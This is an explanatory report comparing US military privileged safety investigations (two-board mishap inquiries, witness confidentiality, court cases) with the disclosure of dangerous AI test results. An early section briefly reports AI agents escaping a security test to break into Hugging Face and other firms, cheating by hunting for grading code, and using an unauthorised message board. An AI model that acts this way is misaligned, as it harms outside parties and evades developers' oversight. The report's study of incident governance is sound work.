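# Privileged safety reporting in armed forces as a model for disclosing AI incidents

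## What is privileged safety reporting, and why compare it with AI incidents?

Privileged safety reporting is a way of investigating accidents that keeps part of what investigators learn secret, so that the people involved have less reason to hide what they know. The US armed forces use it for aircraft crashes and some other serious accidents. One team takes statements in confidence, works out the cause, and keeps the statements and its analysis from courts, disciplinary boards and the public. A second team investigates the same accident to provide evidence for courts and disciplinary boards and to inform the public. Companies that build advanced AI systems have begun to face a similar problem, because their tests sometimes reveal dangerous behaviour and the people who know most about it can have good reasons to say little.

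In a hypothetical case, a mechanic on a night shift skips the inspection of a hydraulic line because the shift is two people short and removing a panel for the inspection would add three hours. The next morning the line fails in flight, the pilot ejects, and the aircraft burns so thoroughly that investigators can learn little from the wreckage. The mechanic has a good idea what happened, but he knows his commander will punish him if he says so.

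If the mechanic keeps quiet, investigators may spend weeks examining the wrong component, while mechanics at other bases that are just as short of staff go on skipping the same inspection. The air force most needs to know why he skipped it, which can't be learned from the wreckage. But other people also have a legitimate interest in the truth. The pilot may have a broken back, and a farmer may have lost a barn. The commander also has a reason to act on what the mechanic did, because letting skipped inspections pass will probably lead to more of them.

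Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call these two aims safety learning, which means using past events to prevent new ones, and accountability, which means holding someone responsible through penalties or corrective action. They write that one system could in theory serve both, but few do, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. For instance, people will report very little through a voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator if they expect a fine. One solution is to build a separate system for each aim.

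The US military takes this approach. It would call the hypothetical crash a mishap, which the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) essentially defines as an unplanned event that causes injury, illness or damage. The services grade mishaps by severity, with Class A the most severe. According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025), a mishap is Class A if it destroys an aircraft, causes a death, or does at least $2.5 million in damage.

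If a colleague had spotted fluid under the aircraft before take-off, the same skipped inspection would have led to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses provide much of the same information as mishaps and are usually far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow similar ratios.

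After a serious mishap, the military runs two investigations. The purpose of the safety investigation, in the Department of Defense's words, is to "Prevent mishaps". The legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and public disclosure. Different people conduct each investigation, but both receive the physical evidence and plain facts. A two-track regime is any system that separates a protected inquiry for learning from an open inquiry for accountability.

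### Four kinds of protection

An investigator who offers to "protect" the mechanic could mean several things, and discussions of incident reporting often run them together.

Anonymity means that nobody except the mechanic knows who made the report. He could post an unsigned note saying that people on the night shift skip the hydraulic inspection. Investigators could not ask him which aircraft were affected or how often it happened, and they would have trouble telling whether he wrote the note out of a grudge. Wei and Heim also point to evidence that people still fear being identified when a reporting system is anonymous. That fear is plausible on a shift of six people, where colleagues might guess who wrote the note.

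With confidentiality, the investigator knows who the mechanic is and promises not to tell anyone else. The investigator can ask follow-up questions, but the mechanic has to rely on that promise and on whatever rules support it if a commander or judge asks for the file.

Immunity from punishment would cover the act itself. If the mechanic had immunity, his commander could not discipline him for skipping the inspection, no matter how the commander learned of it.

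Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain communications or documents, such as conversations between a client and a lawyer, out of court or otherwise prevents their release. It protects what someone said or wrote, but the underlying facts can still be proved by other means. US courts recognise a safety privilege that lets the military withhold parts of a safety investigation. These parts, called privileged safety information, are the statements witnesses gave in confidence and the investigators' analysis, findings and recommendations. The privilege belongs to the head of the government agency, not the witness, which complicates the comparison when the reporting organisation is a private company.

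Privilege keeps outsiders from obtaining the file but does less to restrict insiders who have already read it. For them, the military adds a use restriction, which lets people see information but bars them from using it for certain purposes. Under the Department of Defense instruction, nobody may use privileged safety information to support disciplinary action or to determine liability in a claim. This covers claims by or against the government, so the government cannot use the mechanic's statement to defend itself. In the Air Force, a service member who breaks the restriction commits an offence under military law, according to the first page of the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021).

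The mechanic can get confidentiality, a use restriction and the safety privilege, but not immunity. His commander may still punish him using any evidence that is not privileged, such as a maintenance log showing that the panel never came off. If he tells the same story to the legal investigators, that statement is not protected. If he lies to the safety investigators, the Department of the Air Force removes the privilege from his entire statement and lets commanders use it against him. If the safety investigators find that criminal conduct helped cause the mishap, they must suspend their work and alert criminal investigators.

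Investigators must make a promise of confidentiality explicitly and document it. The promise is meant for witnesses who seem unlikely to speak frankly without it, and investigators may not offer it to every witness as a matter of routine.

The Department of Defense justifies the privilege on the grounds that national defence needs a quick and accurate account of causes. Fairness to the witness is not part of that justification. Speed matters because other aircraft of the same type are still flying with the same hydraulic line, and somebody has to decide within days whether to ground them.

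### What counts as a dangerous test result

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models during training and before release. They often do so inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the model's actions from affecting the outside world. A dangerous test result is evidence from these tests that a model has a hazardous capability, behaves against its developers' intent, or has acted outside its test environment.

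A hazardous capability is something a model can do that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands or circumstances. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers had used a model to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, though neither attack affected systems in use.

Misaligned behaviour is conduct that an AI system's developers did not intend and would not want. OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs and found that agents (AI systems that take actions on a computer to carry out tasks) had increasingly tried to cheat by searching for hidden files and grading code (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

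The clearest example of action outside the test environment is the incident in that report's title. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

One event can belong to all three kinds, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The distinction still matters because each kind corresponds to a different military term. A break-in at another company looks like a mishap, since somebody outside suffered damage. Cheating that the developer catches during training looks more like a near miss. A hazardous capability is a standing condition, closer to what safety specialists call a hazard, like a design flaw in a hydraulic line that has not yet failed. The Department of the Air Force authorises promises of confidentiality for aviation and space mishaps, among others, but not for reports of hazards. Copying these rules word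 for word would therefore leave out a good part of what AI testing finds.

The AI field has no settled vocabulary for describing incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions of an "AI incident" and found that some include events that nearly caused harm, while others require actual harm. It also found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely monitor theirs.

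### Why a developer or an employee might keep quiet

The reason to share such results is similar to the reason to question the mechanic quickly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warned that many models from other developers, including some that anyone can download, would soon have comparable abilities. Those developers could check their own sandboxes if they knew how the agents had escaped.

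But there are also several reasons to stay silent, some of them personal. An engineer who reports that an agent did something alarming may delay a launch that her colleagues have worked on for months, and may reveal that she configured the test badly. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, people who did not report incidents often cited fear of reprisal or of damage to their reputation. Communication can also fail for reasons other than fear. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know that the board existed. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone hid it, and a promise of confidentiality would not have solved the problem.

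Companies also worry about liability, since a written account of what went wrong is useful to anyone who wants to sue. Wei and Heim list fear of liability and uncertainty about the law among the factors that people and firms most often cite when deciding whether to report. They add that firms that expect litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. This is worse than withholding a report, because it leaves less to disclose later.

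Regulators are a related worry. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Union could open investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. Both companies had already volunteered documents about the incidents. The EU's AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A company lawyer could take that as a reason to disclose either more or less next time. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced its own part in it. But when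 a capability or behaviour never leaves the laboratory, no outsider is in a position to report it.

Competition can also discourage disclosure, because a useful report may have to describe how the developer trained the model. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to share such details. Developers also have reasons for caution besides self-interest, since a full description of a new way to attack computer systems helps attackers as well as defenders.

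As for reputation, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how they had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. OpenAI nevertheless announced the same week that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. So companies sometimes disclose such results despite the pressure to stay silent, and a reputation for care may be valuable to them. It is hard to say how often that pressure prevents disclosure, since outsiders know only about the results that somebody disclosed.

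### Why the military, and not civil aviation

People who propose incident reporting for AI usually look to civil aviation. Wei and Heim found that commentators most often cite the voluntary programmes of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA does not regulate airlines, it removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. In the military arrangement, the organisation that promises confidentiality also operated the aircraft, employs the witnesses and can discipline them. The military also pairs a confidential inquiry into a particular accident with an open one, whereas NASA's system collects voluntary reports from across an industry.

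That first difference is a good reason to make the comparison. A frontier AI developer is in much the same position after an incident as an air force after a crash, because it built and ran the system, pays the witnesses, and can end their careers. But the comparison takes some extrapolation. The nine industries in Wei and Heim's review include nuclear power, rail and healthcare, but not the armed forces. An air force is also part of a government, and courts already accept its privilege, whereas a company that withholds its analysis of its own accident may simply be protecting itself.

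The question is which parts of the military arrangement could carry over to AI. A promise of confidentiality might suit an engineer at a private company but do little for the company itself. A defence agency that tests its own AI systems could perhaps use the existing rules almost unchanged. Either way, secrecy would keep some findings from people with a stake in them. After an Air Force crash, the pilot's family can read the legal investigation's report but has no right to see the safety investigators' conclusions. With AI, the people in the family's position would include a company whose servers an AI agent broke into and members of the public who use the model.

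## How do US forces run two investigations of one accident?

Three documents govern what the Air Force does after a crash like the one in the hypothetical case. The Department of Defense instruction on mishaps sets rules for every service, and the Department of the Air Force instruction on safety investigations gives the procedure for following them. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) sets the rules for the separate legal investigation.

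None of the three documents is new, but all appear to be in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, has entries from as late as August 2026 and still gives the mishap instruction as the 2011 text with a change from June 2019, which only moved responsibility for the document to another office. The Air Force's safety instruction dates from March 2021. The Air Force's command for Europe and Africa certified its supplement to the legal instruction as current in November 2025. Some details are out of date, such as the 2011 text's $2 million damage threshold for a Class A mishap, which is lower than the one Air Combat Command now uses.

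### Who opens the two investigations

A safety investigation follows every Class A, B or C mishap. The commander who orders it, called the convening authority, normally heads the major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions) responsible for the aircraft or the injured people. For an on-duty Class A mishap, that commander may not delegate the role, though the Air Force's chief of safety can take it over.

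The Department of Defense also requires a legal investigation if the mishap destroyed an aircraft, if officials expect a lawsuit or disciplinary action, or if the public is likely to take a strong interest. The hypothetical crash would qualify on several grounds, since the aircraft burned, the farmer may sue, and the mechanic's commander is considering discipline. The Air Force does not let commanders use the safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation, presumably because privileged findings would then influence a disciplinary process.

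At Air Combat Command, the flight safety office picks the members of the Safety Investigation Board, and the command's lawyers manage the legal board, which the Air Force calls an Accident Investigation Board. The boards work independently of each other, but both sit inside the organisation that lost the aircraft. The Air Force's membership rules partly make up for this. The safety board cannot include anyone with a personal interest in the outcome, and at least one member must equal or outrank the most senior person directly involved, so that the board does not have to fault someone senior to all its members.

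### The safety board's first month

A temporary team, the Interim Safety Board, secures evidence before the Safety Investigation Board arrives, because some evidence does not last long. If a flight data recorder stays powered after a crash, for example, its information can become useless in as little as 30 minutes. The interim board cuts power to the recorders, takes samples of hydraulic fluid and fuel, and photographs marks on the ground before the weather changes them. It also keeps witnesses apart until it has interviewed them. It asks them only what happened or what they saw, and leaves detailed questions to the Safety Investigation Board.

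According to Air Combat Command, the main board convenes within days and has about thirty days to finish. Its members spend the first week to ten days gathering facts at the crash site and interviewing witnesses, then two weeks on findings and recommendations. The convening authority can accept their report or tell them to investigate further.

The members are specialists in flying and maintaining that type of aircraft. They do not have to meet a substantial burden of proof, so they could name the skipped inspection as a cause on evidence that would not satisfy a court. This lets them work quickly, but it is also a good reason not to treat their conclusions as proof of anyone's guilt. If they find that the mechanic's actions were a cause, they send him a letter inviting him to read their final message and respond.

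The safety board writes its report in two parts. One part is purely factual, and the Accident Investigation Board includes all of it in a public report. The other part is privileged and contains the confidential testimony and a record of the safety board's deliberations.

### Keeping people and evidence apart

Investigators find it difficult to hand over facts without conclusions, because they remember what they concluded. The Department of Defense therefore bars anyone who conducts the safety investigation from conducting the legal investigation of the same mishap. People in full-time safety jobs may not join any legal board, since they routinely read privileged reports. The Air Force applies the same separation to technical advisers. It also keeps legal investigators out of the safety board's meetings and its briefing to the convening authority. Members of the safety board may not be witnesses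 before another board investigating the same mishap, except to supply facts that board cannot get elsewhere.

The Air Force allows one exception. A pilot or commander who served on the Accident Investigation Board can ask to read the privileged findings if he needs them to do his regular job safely. He must wait until his board's report has final approval, so that the findings can't influence it.

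The safety board usually has first claim on the evidence, but criminal investigators come ahead of it, as does the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the civilian accident investigator, if the crash involved a civil aircraft. The safety board must give the legal board all the non-privileged evidence it gathered, including anything its own report did not use, as soon as it can do so without interfering with its work. Until then, it must let legal investigators see the crash site and the physical evidence.

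The safety board must give the legal investigators whole original records instead of extracts. If it passed on only the three pages of a maintenance log that mentioned the hydraulic panel, the legal investigators could guess what the board was thinking. For the same reason, a document becomes privileged if a board member highlights part of it, although the clean original is still not privileged.

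Technical experts may have to write two reports. An engineer from the aircraft's manufacturer could state in a non-privileged report that the hydraulic line cracked from wear, and that such a crack would probably drain the system. In that report, she could not say that the crack caused the mishap or recommend ways to prevent another mishap. Conclusions that draw on confidential statements or the board's discussions go into a separate privileged report.

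The Accident Investigation Board then has to work out for itself what happened, without anything the mechanic said in confidence. It might correctly conclude that a worn line failed but never learn that the night shift was skipping inspections because it was understaffed. Someone who read only the public report could not tell what was missing.

### How a witness gets a promise of confidentiality

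The mechanic's statement is not protected when the interview begins. The interviewer first reads him an agreement for non-privileged witnesses and must tell him that any legal investigators will receive his statement and that the public may be able to obtain it. If he shows no reluctance, he signs the agreement and the interview goes ahead on those terms.

If a witness hesitates and the investigators believe they need his account, the board's president or investigating officer can promise him confidentiality. They decide witness by witness, based on whether he seems reluctant to cooperate or appears to have an interest in keeping quiet. If he becomes reluctant during an unprotected interview, the interviewer ends it, seeks approval to promise confidentiality, has him sign a different agreement, and starts a new interview. Whatever he said before the break presumably stays unprotected.

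Because the promise has to be explicit and documented, the mechanic signs an agreement, and the interviewer reads out a script and records it. The investigators must also make clear that the promise covers only what he tells them, not what he tells the Accident Investigation Board. He does not testify under oath, but he would still lose the privilege if he lied. If he refuses to talk, the investigators can discuss with his commander whether to order him to take part.

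These rules have the odd effect of rewarding hesitation, because a mechanic who holds back may be promised protection that a colleague who volunteers everything at once does not get. This makes sense if the aim is to obtain information the board would not otherwise get, but it is hard on the more forthcoming witness.

Practice may be less strict than the written instruction. Maynes, the author of *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know*, is a flight safety official at Air Mobility Command, which operates transport and tanker aircraft. He tells mechanics that the investigating officer will interview everyone in the mishap sequence and must inform them that the Air Force does not use privileged safety information to punish people. His account makes confidentiality sound more automatic than the instruction does, and a mechanic who relied on his account could sign the wrong form.

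He would not have that option in a civilian investigation. The NTSB does not treat witness statements as privileged, and it puts the relevant parts in its public record, according to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet that compares the two systems.

The Air Force may also offer a promise of confidentiality to contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment and are taking part in the safety investigation, and to foreign governments that hold relevant evidence. If a manufacturer's engineer writes a technical report under such a promise, the Air Force keeps the only copy, and the engineer must hand over or destroy her notes. This is the part of the rules closest to what an AI company might want, but the contractor is helping with a government investigation and does not control the resulting report.

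The promise is available only for some kinds of mishap. The Air Force authorises it for those involving aviation, space, guided missiles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, nuclear weapons safety and friendly fire. It excludes off-duty mishaps and those involving ground activities, motor vehicles, ships, small arms, explosives or chemical agents. It also excludes hazards and what it calls incidents, a limit that would matter for military tests of AI.

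The Department of Defense is more permissive. It also lets investigators make promises after mishaps involving complex systems or equipment and operations unique to the military, and the head of a military department can add other categories for national security reasons. In the Air Force, investigators need approval from the chief of safety or the vice commander of the Air Force Safety Center to make a promise after a complex mishap outside the usual list.

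Even when investigators cannot promise witnesses confidentiality, the safety board's analysis is still privileged. After a serious truck accident, for instance, legal investigators could obtain the driver's statement but not the board's conclusions.

### What the privilege covers

The privilege covers confidential statements and the investigators' analysis, findings and recommendations, as well as drafts, notes and the comments senior officers add when they review the report. It also covers anything derived from a confidential statement and indirect references to one. A sentence such as "the board learned that the panel had not been removed" could be privileged if the board learned this from the mechanic's confidential statement.

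Raw recorder data is not privileged, and neither is an animation made only from it. An animation is privileged if it includes the investigators' interpretation or a confidential account. A photograph of the broken line is not privileged, even with a ruler beside it for scale, but a photograph with the board's arrows on it is, and so is one of a staged reconstruction. Cockpit voice recordings are not privileged, although the Air Force may have other grounds for withholding them from the public. The pilot's account of the 72 hours before the flight is privileged only if he gave it under a promise of confidentiality, and investigators should make every attempt to get it without one.

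The two instructions differ on some points, such as when animations made from flight operations quality assurance data, which aircraft record during routine flying, are privileged. The Department of Defense does not consider the animations privileged if they are uninterpreted, but the Air Force does if a safety board requested them.

The safety board must also give the legal board ordinary records that it collected only because of something a witness said. If the mechanic mentions the staff shortage, the safety board will probably ask for the night shift's rosters. The rosters existed before the crash, so they seem to count as factual evidence that the legal board should receive. But a list of the nights that interested the safety board would be privileged, because it would reveal part of what the mechanic said.

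### Forbidden uses and criminal conduct

The use restriction covers much more than courts-martial and lawsuits. A commander may not rely on privileged safety information to reprimand the mechanic, give him a poor performance report, block his promotion or refuse to let him re-enlist. A board reviewing whether the pilot should keep flying may not use it either, nor may officials deciding whether he was injured in the line of duty. The Air Force will not release it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Judges and a few senior members of Congress can get limited access under separate rules.

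The Department of the Air Force's *Privileged Safety Information (PSI) Cover Sheet* (2023) lists criminal prosecution, dismissal and civil liability among the possible penalties for misuse. The restriction also applies to people who should not have seen the information.

When safety investigators suspend their work because a crime helped cause the mishap, they must preserve the evidence and tell the convening authority. If the evidence is credible, that commander notifies law enforcement and decides whether and when the safety investigation can resume. The legal investigators then receive all non-privileged material and the names of all witnesses, while the convening authority protects the privileged material. For example, the legal investigators would learn that a mechanic had talked to the safety board, but not what he said.

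This leaves the mechanic at some risk. Neglecting a duty can itself be an offence under military law, so a strict commander might treat the skipped inspection as a crime. The mechanic's confidential statement would still be protected, but investigators would know whom to question.

### Who else can learn from the findings

The privilege can also hinder prevention. Maynes reports that aircrews had long received mandatory quarterly briefings on privileged findings, but the Air Force did not require them for mechanics. In August 2024, its chief of safety, Major General Sean Choquette, extended the requirement to mechanics after a rise in maintenance-related mishaps, which had killed two people in about two years. Mechanics must complete training and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can hear the findings.

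Maynes had been trying to get this information to mechanics in his command since 2004. He calls the briefings a proven tool for aircrews but gives no figures. His account still suggests that a system built to spread lessons left out many people who could have used them.

The simplest way around the restrictions is to sanitise the report. Safety staff remove the date and place of the mishap, the aircraft's serial number and the names of everyone involved. They also remove the confidential statements, anything derived from them, and any other detail that could identify the mishap or a confidential source. The remaining findings and recommendations are no longer privileged.

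Department of Defense rules allow only a service's safety centre to sanitise and release a report, although the Air Force lets local safety offices prepare sanitised versions for use within their own wing. Sanitised reports do not automatically become public, because they may still contain trade secrets or technical data that the law restricts.

Sanitising a report does not always hide which mishap it describes. If the hypothetical crash had been on the evening news, readers would recognise it from the burned aircraft and ruined barn, even without a date. The Department of Defense bars the release of a report if the sequence of events would identify the mishap. The best-known mishaps are therefore likely to be among the hardest to share in sanitised form.

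If a sanitised report would not be enough, the Air Force can show privileged findings to a contractor that needs them for a specific safety purpose, such as redesigning the hydraulic line. The contractor must first sign a non-disclosure agreement that identifies the information, explains why the contractor needs it and sets rules for copying. The contractor also agrees to protect the information in litigation, return or destroy it on request, and pass media enquiries to the military. Each employee who will see the information also signs a personal agreement.

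The company's engineers can use the findings to fix the part, but the Air Force does not let the material reach the general counsel's office, where lawyers could use it to prepare a defence, or the public relations staff. Contractors may see confidential witness statements only if they directly support the safety investigation.

Other US agencies and allied forces can receive privileged findings about similar aircraft or systems under formal agreements. They must protect the information adequately and offer similar information in return. If they fail to protect it, they must give it back, and sharing stops until they fix the problem. They never receive confidential statements or anything that would identify the source. In a joint investigation with allies, American investigators may promise confidentiality only if every other participating country would give the US part of the report similar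 protection.

After 30 years, a service may choose to release the findings of a safety report if doing so would not harm national defence or the privilege itself. Confidential statements stay secret, and the Air Force also withholds the analysis and recommendations.

### The hypothetical crash, item by item

The table shows how the Air Force's rules apply to the evidence from the hypothetical crash. In this example, the mechanic was promised confidentiality but his shift supervisor was not.

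| Evidence | Which board gets it | Who may read or examine it | What it may be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage, including the hydraulic line | The safety board, then the legal board | Both boards and their experts | Prevention, discipline, claims and lawsuits |
| Raw flight recorder data | Both | Both boards, and often the public after a security check | Prevention, discipline, claims and lawsuits |
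| Maintenance log showing that the panel never came off | Both | Both boards and the mechanic's commander; the public may get a copy without private details | Prevention, discipline, claims and lawsuits |
| The mechanic's confidential statement | Safety board only | Safety investigators, and safety staff who need it | Prevention only |
| The same account, if he repeats it to the legal board | Legal board | Legal investigators, commanders and lawyers, and possibly the public | Discipline, claims and lawsuits |
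| The supervisor's statement, made without a promise | Both | Both boards, and possibly the public | Prevention, discipline, claims and lawsuits |
| The engineer's report on how the line cracked | Both | Both boards, and possibly the public if it contains no trade secrets | Prevention, discipline, claims and lawsuits |
| The engineer's second report, which draws on the mechanic's account | Safety board only | Safety investigators, and safety staff who need it | Prevention only |
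| Photographs with the safety board's markings | Safety board only | Safety investigators, and others with an approved safety need | Prevention only |
| The finding that short staffing led to the skipped inspection | Safety board only | Air Force staff with a safety need, and outsiders under an agreement | Prevention only |
| A sanitised version of that finding | Neither; safety staff prepare it afterwards | Air Force personnel generally, but not automatically the public | Training and other purposes, free of the privilege's restrictions |

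The farmer can use the legal board's report to support a claim, but he cannot see the finding about staffing. The mechanic's commander may be able to read that finding to prevent further mishaps, but is not allowed to use it as evidence in a disciplinary case. The mechanic might want the finding released, since it puts part of the blame on whoever left the shift two people short, but he cannot release it because the privilege does not belong to him.

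### The Army and the Navy

The Department of Defense's rules also bind the other services, so the basic split is the same. The services differ mainly in the legal investigation. The Air Force has a special accident board with its own instruction, while the Army and Navy use more general procedures. A joint instruction that the U.S. Air Force (2004) issued with the other services lists the Army's regulation for investigating officers and the Navy's Manual of the Judge Advocate General. The Marine Corps uses the Navy's manual, according to Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines. Witnesses in these administrative investigations may testify under oath and have a lawyer, according to the joint instruction.

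Each service also has its own handbook for safety investigations. The Army's dates from July 2023, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. When a mishap involves more than one service, those services normally form a single safety board with members from each. The service with the greater loss usually convenes the board under its own rules.

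## What law protects the confidential investigation, in the United States and in allied forces?

Federal judges created the safety privilege. Congress's law on aircraft accident reports excludes safety investigations, so the U.S. Air Force's safety instruction describes privileged safety information as exempt from disclosure under case law. The limits of the protection therefore come mainly from a few lawsuits, often between an injured service member and a manufacturer.

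### Machin v. Zuckert

On 17 May 1956, a B-25 bomber took off from Lowry Air Force Base in Denver. One of the pilots soon reported that a propeller was spinning too fast, and the aircraft crashed as the crew tried to return. Jack Machin was the only survivor. He remembered the right propeller spinning too fast and then failing to feather (turn its blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag), so he sued United Aircraft, which had made the propeller assemblies.

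Machin wanted the Air Force's investigation report to support his case. An official had let him read it briefly without taking notes. The government later said the official had no authority to do so. The Air Force refused to give Machin a copy but offered a summary and a list of witnesses. He then subpoenaed the Secretary of the Air Force, who claimed executive privilege, the government's right to keep some of its internal information out of court.

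The Air Force argued that its investigators had to promise witnesses confidentiality because they could not compel anyone to testify. Its Inspector General said the same problem applied to companies, whose technical representatives helped to investigate crashes. He did not expect them to blame their own employers if plaintiffs could use what they wrote. The Air Force did not argue that the report contained military secrets, unlike the government in the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v. Reynolds* (1953), in which widows had sought the report on a bomber that crashed while testing secret electronic equipment.

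In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, largely accepted this argument. It protected the testimony of private parties who took part in the investigation and any conclusions based on that testimony. It also protected passages that reflected the Air Force's deliberations or policy recommendations. The court reasoned that disclosure would hamper an important government programme and might weaken part of the military.

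The decision was easier because the government was not a party to Machin's lawsuit and the Secretary had been cooperative, at least after the court prodded him. He had offered to supply 34 photographs of the wreckage and to let Machin question Air Force witnesses, who could refresh their memories from their earlier statements.

The court did not protect the factual findings of Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage. Unlike the mechanic in the hypothetical crash, these men were helping to investigate, and the court thought they would write the same reports even if a litigant might read them. The Secretary then offered Machin the mechanics' reports with all opinions deleted. In a second ruling, the court said this disclosed too little. The privilege did not cover any opinion by the mechanics that United Aircraft's negligence might have caused a propeller defect.

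The court also refused to let the Secretary decide which passages were privileged. It sent the full reports to a trial judge, who would read them and make that decision. The dispute was still going in January 1964, nearly eight years after the crash, when the government was back before the same three D.C. Circuit judges in *In re Subpoena Served Upon Eugene M. Zuckert* (1964).

The military now claims a somewhat broader privilege than the court recognized in 1963. Current rules treat all of a safety investigator's analysis as privileged, whether or not it draws on anything a witness said in confidence. Later courts have tended to accept this broader privilege.

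### United States v. Weber Aircraft

Two decades later, the Supreme Court considered whether litigants could get around *Machin* by using the Freedom of Information Act. In October 1973, the engine of an Air Force F-106B failed in flight, and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, suffered severe injuries when he ejected. He sued several companies over the design and manufacture of the ejection equipment. Two of them, Weber Aircraft and Mills Manufacturing, wanted the statements that safety investigators had taken from Hoover and from the airman who rigged and maintained his parachute.

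The Air Force gave the companies the entire legal investigation and some factual parts of the safety investigation, but withheld the two statements. *Machin* prevented the companies from getting the statements through discovery, the pretrial process in which litigants obtain evidence from each other and from third parties. So they requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, as any member of the public could.

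The Freedom of Information Act exempts internal government memos that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. An appeals court held that this exemption did not include the safety privilege, because Congress had not mentioned the privilege when it wrote the act. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the exemption applied because, under *Machin v. Zuckert*, a litigant could not normally get such documents just by showing that they were relevant. Without the exemption, a company that failed to get a statement through discovery could get it by filing a public records request.

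The Court added that the public might lose very little through secrecy, since witnesses would not have given the government this information without a promise of confidentiality. This argument depends on the claim about witnesses, for which the Court relied on a general's sworn statement without testing it.

The decision is narrow. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, Samuel Alito, who argued the case for the government, told the justices that the companies had not challenged the privilege's validity or scope. The Court therefore assumed, without deciding, that the statements were privileged. It also left open whether a civilian's statement to Air Force investigators counts as an internal government memo, which would matter to a company engineer.

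Weber Aircraft also argued that it could not fairly defend itself against Hoover without seeing his statement. The Court replied that the company could make that argument to the judge in Hoover's lawsuit, because a litigant with an unusual need may sometimes obtain privileged material.

### Lofgren v. Polaris

Polaris, a manufacturer of off-road vehicles, later tried to show such a need. Christopher Lofgren, a West Point cadet, had sued the company after he was injured driving one of its vehicles during an Army training exercise. The Army was not a party to the lawsuit, but it had conducted both a legal and a safety investigation. It gave the two sides the full legal report and a redacted safety report.

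Polaris asked for the redacted passages, although it apparently already knew their contents. It had received an unredacted draft of the safety report and passed it to Lofgren, and there was no evidence that anyone had authorised either disclosure. The court had barred Polaris from using the draft in discovery. Polaris believed the passages would help its case and argued that it was unfair to release one report without the other.

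In *Lofgren v. Polaris Industries Inc* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee rejected most of this argument. Judge Eli Richardson weighed five factors: the relevance of the passages, the other evidence available, the seriousness of the case, the government's role in it, and the risk that disclosure would make government employees more timid. The passages were relevant and the case was serious, but Polaris could inspect the vehicle and the site, question Army witnesses, and use the legal report.

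Judge Richardson gave considerable weight to the effect on future investigations. The general in charge of the Army's safety centre had declared that release would seriously undermine its safety programme. Richardson also noted that Polaris had cited no case in which a litigant's need had overcome the privilege. He was reluctant to let the company benefit from a leak, and he thought that the privilege would lose its purpose if judges lifted it whenever the two reports disagreed.

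Still, the judge read the full report in private and found that the Army had redacted too much. He ordered the Army to release all or part of three sentences. Two described what happened as the vehicle crested a berm, and the third recorded a physical observation.

He also warned that he might exclude some or all of the legal report from the trial, because it could be unfair to let Lofgren use it freely when Polaris could not answer with the safety report. This approach is useful for any two-track regime, since it lets a judge limit the unfairness of withholding one report without having to release that report.

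*Lofgren* is a trial court's decision and does not bind other courts, but it shows that the privilege can cover a vehicle accident as well as an air crash. It also shows that the privilege can work against a company, because Polaris wanted the government's analysis and could not get it. An AI developer would more often want to withhold its own analysis.

### What Congress requires the military to disclose

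In 1992, Congress passed a law on military aircraft accidents, which is now section 2254 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*. Its disclosure rules apply to accident investigations, which it defines as every kind except safety investigations. The law does not explicitly make safety investigations privileged.

The military must, on request, release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other facts from an accident investigation before the final report comes out. This applies only if the material is the kind that the final report would make public, and if early release would not undermine either investigation or compromise national security. Safety investigators may not handle the release.

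The law also requires the final accident report to give the investigators' opinion about the cause if they have enough evidence to form one. Otherwise, they must describe any factors they believe contributed substantially. The public therefore gets an official explanation of the crash, though the safety board may have reached a different one.

But nobody may use that published opinion as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident, or treat it as an admission of liability. After the hypothetical crash, the farmer could support his claim with the maintenance log and photographs in the legal board's report. He could not offer the board's opinion that a worn hydraulic line caused the crash, so he would need his own expert. The restriction mentions only civil and criminal proceedings, so it might not stop a commander from citing the opinion in a letter of reprimand.

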